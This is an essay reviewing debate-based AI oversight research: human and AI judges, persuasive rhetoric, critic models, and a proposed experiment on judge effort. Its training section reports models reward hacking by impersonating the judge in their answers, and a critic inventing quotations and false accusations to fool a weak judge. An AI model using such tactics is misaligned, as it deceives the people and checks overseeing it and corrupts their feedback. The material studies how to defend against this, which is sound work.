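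### The same debates with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues used topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read no more than 600 words, which takes two to three minutes.

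Before the debate, 38 of 92 people chose the right statement, and afterwards 53 did. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. In consultancy, the number of correct answers fell from 41 to 39 out of 80.

The evidence that the debate group improved is stronger than the evidence that it ended above chance. The group began below chance, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

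Spending longer on the debate didn't improve accuracy. In another condition, people discussed what they had read in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The larger AI judges' training data probably included many of these facts, so debate could help them less.

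The human judges knew less than the debaters and had no certified quotations to make up the difference. In one debate, the first debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other said that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably carry passengers at supersonic speeds. A judge who didn't know whether either claim was true had to decide which sounded more plausible, although an encyclopedia would have settled the question in seconds. A leaf claim that depends only on a fact is easy to judge with a trusted source, but without one the judgment may be little better than a guess.

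### The same evidence in a different style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can sway a judge. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

- The speaker kept returning to a fact from the opening as the point of reference.
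- The speaker used a logical fallacy.
- The speaker used technical or legal jargon.
- The speaker argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason.

Each of 369 people judged one debate without seeing the story. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the result applies to rhetoric selected to persuade, not to style in general.

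Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole gap, because the order was fixed within each story. That side went first in two stories and second in the other two, and the two where it went first may have been easier.

The debates were about 610 to 830 words long. Participants had to keep each turn open for a minimum time, based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute. Even so, Liu and colleagues excluded 29 of 400 people for reading faster than 400 words a minute. A judge who finished quickly may therefore just have been careless.

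These judges had both gaps. In one story, a high-school quarterback goes missing. His mother says his packed lunch was still on the kitchen counter that afternoon, but the narrator has seen it in his locker. Two quotations can give the judge both facts, but the judge still has to notice that they conflict and infer that the mother is lying.

Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. We would expect this difference if people judge concrete objects more reliably than motives. But it doesn't show that pointing judges to physical evidence would help, because better judges may look for it anyway. A judge who can't assess an unfamiliar leaf claim may rely instead on how confidently or technically a debater states it.

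### When nothing is hidden

Most of the recent evidence on the understanding gap comes from AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and decided whether the solution was right.

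The score in the table is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. It penalises a judge who approves everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
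| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

A critic helps less when the judge can already assess the solution. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because these improved the judge's performance without a critic. It also fell, to 3.3 points, when they replaced the judge with the same model as the debaters.

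Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. A useful objection might name an input on which the program fails. The judge can then trace the program on that input without understanding why its author wrote it that way. This is much like reaching a simple leaf claim in one step.

The judges in the last two rows often didn't check the solution themselves. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that the judge had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critic reduced the judge's effort but didn't improve its verdicts.

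Rebuttals again made little difference. In the three pairings where debate worked, removing everything after the critic's opening changed at most 6% of verdicts. These debates had only two rounds of speeches, so they are weak evidence about disputes that need ten rounds.

### Training against a judge

The debaters in the experiments above had not been trained to win in front of the judge they faced. Training matters because it can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

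In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, didn't know the answers. In the baseline, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read only Alice's solution before grading it. In debate, it also read a short critique by Bob, who was rewarded for convincing it that Alice was wrong.

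With debate, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell in the baseline. The baseline model learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

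The length of the judge's written assessments is a rough measure of its effort. In the baseline, the assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, a sixfold reduction. But they also became superficial and the judge accepted more wrong answers, so a measure of effort is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

A second experiment gives better evidence that debate can replace some of a judge's work. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. When Alice could also reply to Bob's critique, this judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with the critique alone, so her short reply made up for much of the reasoning that the judge could no longer do.

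Without Alice's reply, Bob often fooled the weakened judge by inventing quotations or falsely saying that she had misread the question. The judge could see the original text but wasn't checking it, so certified quotations might have prevented some of this.

Bob's critiques had to be 50 to 150 words long. In early trials without a limit, he wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The limit protected the judge, but it also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors in detail and left him little room to teach the judge an unfamiliar concept. Even with limits, the outcome may depend on the setup. In a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

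Kenton and colleagues also point out that finding a mistake may not settle these debates. The judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. If Bob exposes such a step, the judge may have to solve the whole problem. In the theory's argument trees, a false subclaim is supposed to count against the claim above it, which spares the judge this work.

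The judge also assessed each debate eight times, and the reward was the average of its verdicts. Doing the same with human judges would require eight readings of each debate.

### What this means for an unfamiliar leaf claim

The table compares what each judge read with what each judge lacked.

| Experiment | What the judge read | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | About 1,000 words | Information: the story |
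| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, in sessions of about 11 minutes | Mostly information: the scientific sources |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Up to 600 words | Information: facts most people haven't learned |
| Liu and colleagues | About 610 to 830 words | Both: the story and the solution |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | A problem, a solution and up to two rounds of speeches | Understanding |
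| Kenton and colleagues | A problem, a solution and a critique of up to 150 words | Understanding |

The human judges mostly lacked information, while the AI judges in the last two rows lacked understanding. Suppose a debate about a medical trial ends with the claim that 12 patients died. A person can check this against a certified quotation, and the results with hidden stories are encouraging for claims like this. If the debate instead ends with the claim that the patients' ages don't explain the result, a person could read every page of the trial and still not know how to check it. The judges in OpenAI's physics debates were in this position, and they struggled.

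The results with AI judges may not carry over to people. A smaller model from the same family as the debaters was usually trained on text with the same technical vocabulary, even if it reasons less well. A person may have to learn those terms first. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing much more capable AI could fail in different ways.

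### Measuring minutes at several depths

A direct test of the exponential saving would use the same questions with deeper and deeper trees, and record accuracy and minutes at each depth. It could work like this:

1. Choose questions with known answers. Some should require only facts from a long text, and others should require concepts that the judges haven't learned.
2. Prepare trees for each question with a branching factor of 3 and depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each deeper tree breaks the leaf claims of the one before into smaller claims.
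3. Give half of the trees a true root claim and half a false one, with a known false leaf claim.
4. Let the debaters choose a path. Record whether it reaches the false leaf, to separate Bob's mistakes from the judge's.
5. Show the judge the leaf claim. Let them open its ancestor claims, definitions and sources when they need them, and time each one.
6. Let the judge decide when to stop. A time limit would fix the quantity that the test is meant to measure.

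Nobody should judge the same question at two depths, because they would remember the first debate.

Using the same questions guards against a misleading result, because splitting claims unnecessarily makes a tree larger and exaggerates the saving from reading one path. If judges are equally accurate with the nine leaf claims of the shallowest tree, the extra levels haven't saved them any work. For comparison, other groups of judges should spend the same number of minutes answering alone, listening to one adviser or checking random leaf claims.

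The test needs at least four depths because two measurements fit almost any curve. This table shows two possible results, with invented times:

| | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf claims in the tree | 9 | 81 | 729 | 6,561 |
| Minutes per verdict, if each level adds one minute | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Minutes per verdict, if each level adds 50% | 4 | 9 | 20 | 46 |

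In the second row of times, the judge's effort also grows exponentially, though more slowly than the tree. The two results are three minutes apart at depth 4, a gap that differences between readers could easily hide, and 36 minutes apart at depth 8.

Either result would support debate only if judges remained as accurate at greater depths. If their accuracy fell, the researchers would have to add the minutes spent on any repeated debates or extra judges needed to restore it. They could also teach the relevant concepts to half of the judges beforehand. The difference in minutes between the two groups would show how much of the effort at each depth came from the understanding gap.

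About 200 verdicts at each depth would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Four depths would need 800 verdicts, or about 147 hours of judging at 11 minutes each. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions took about 164 hours, so a test of this size is practical for one type of question. The comparison groups and the second type of question would multiply the judging time. The understanding questions would also need a steady supply of new judges or new subjects, because people learn the concepts as they go.
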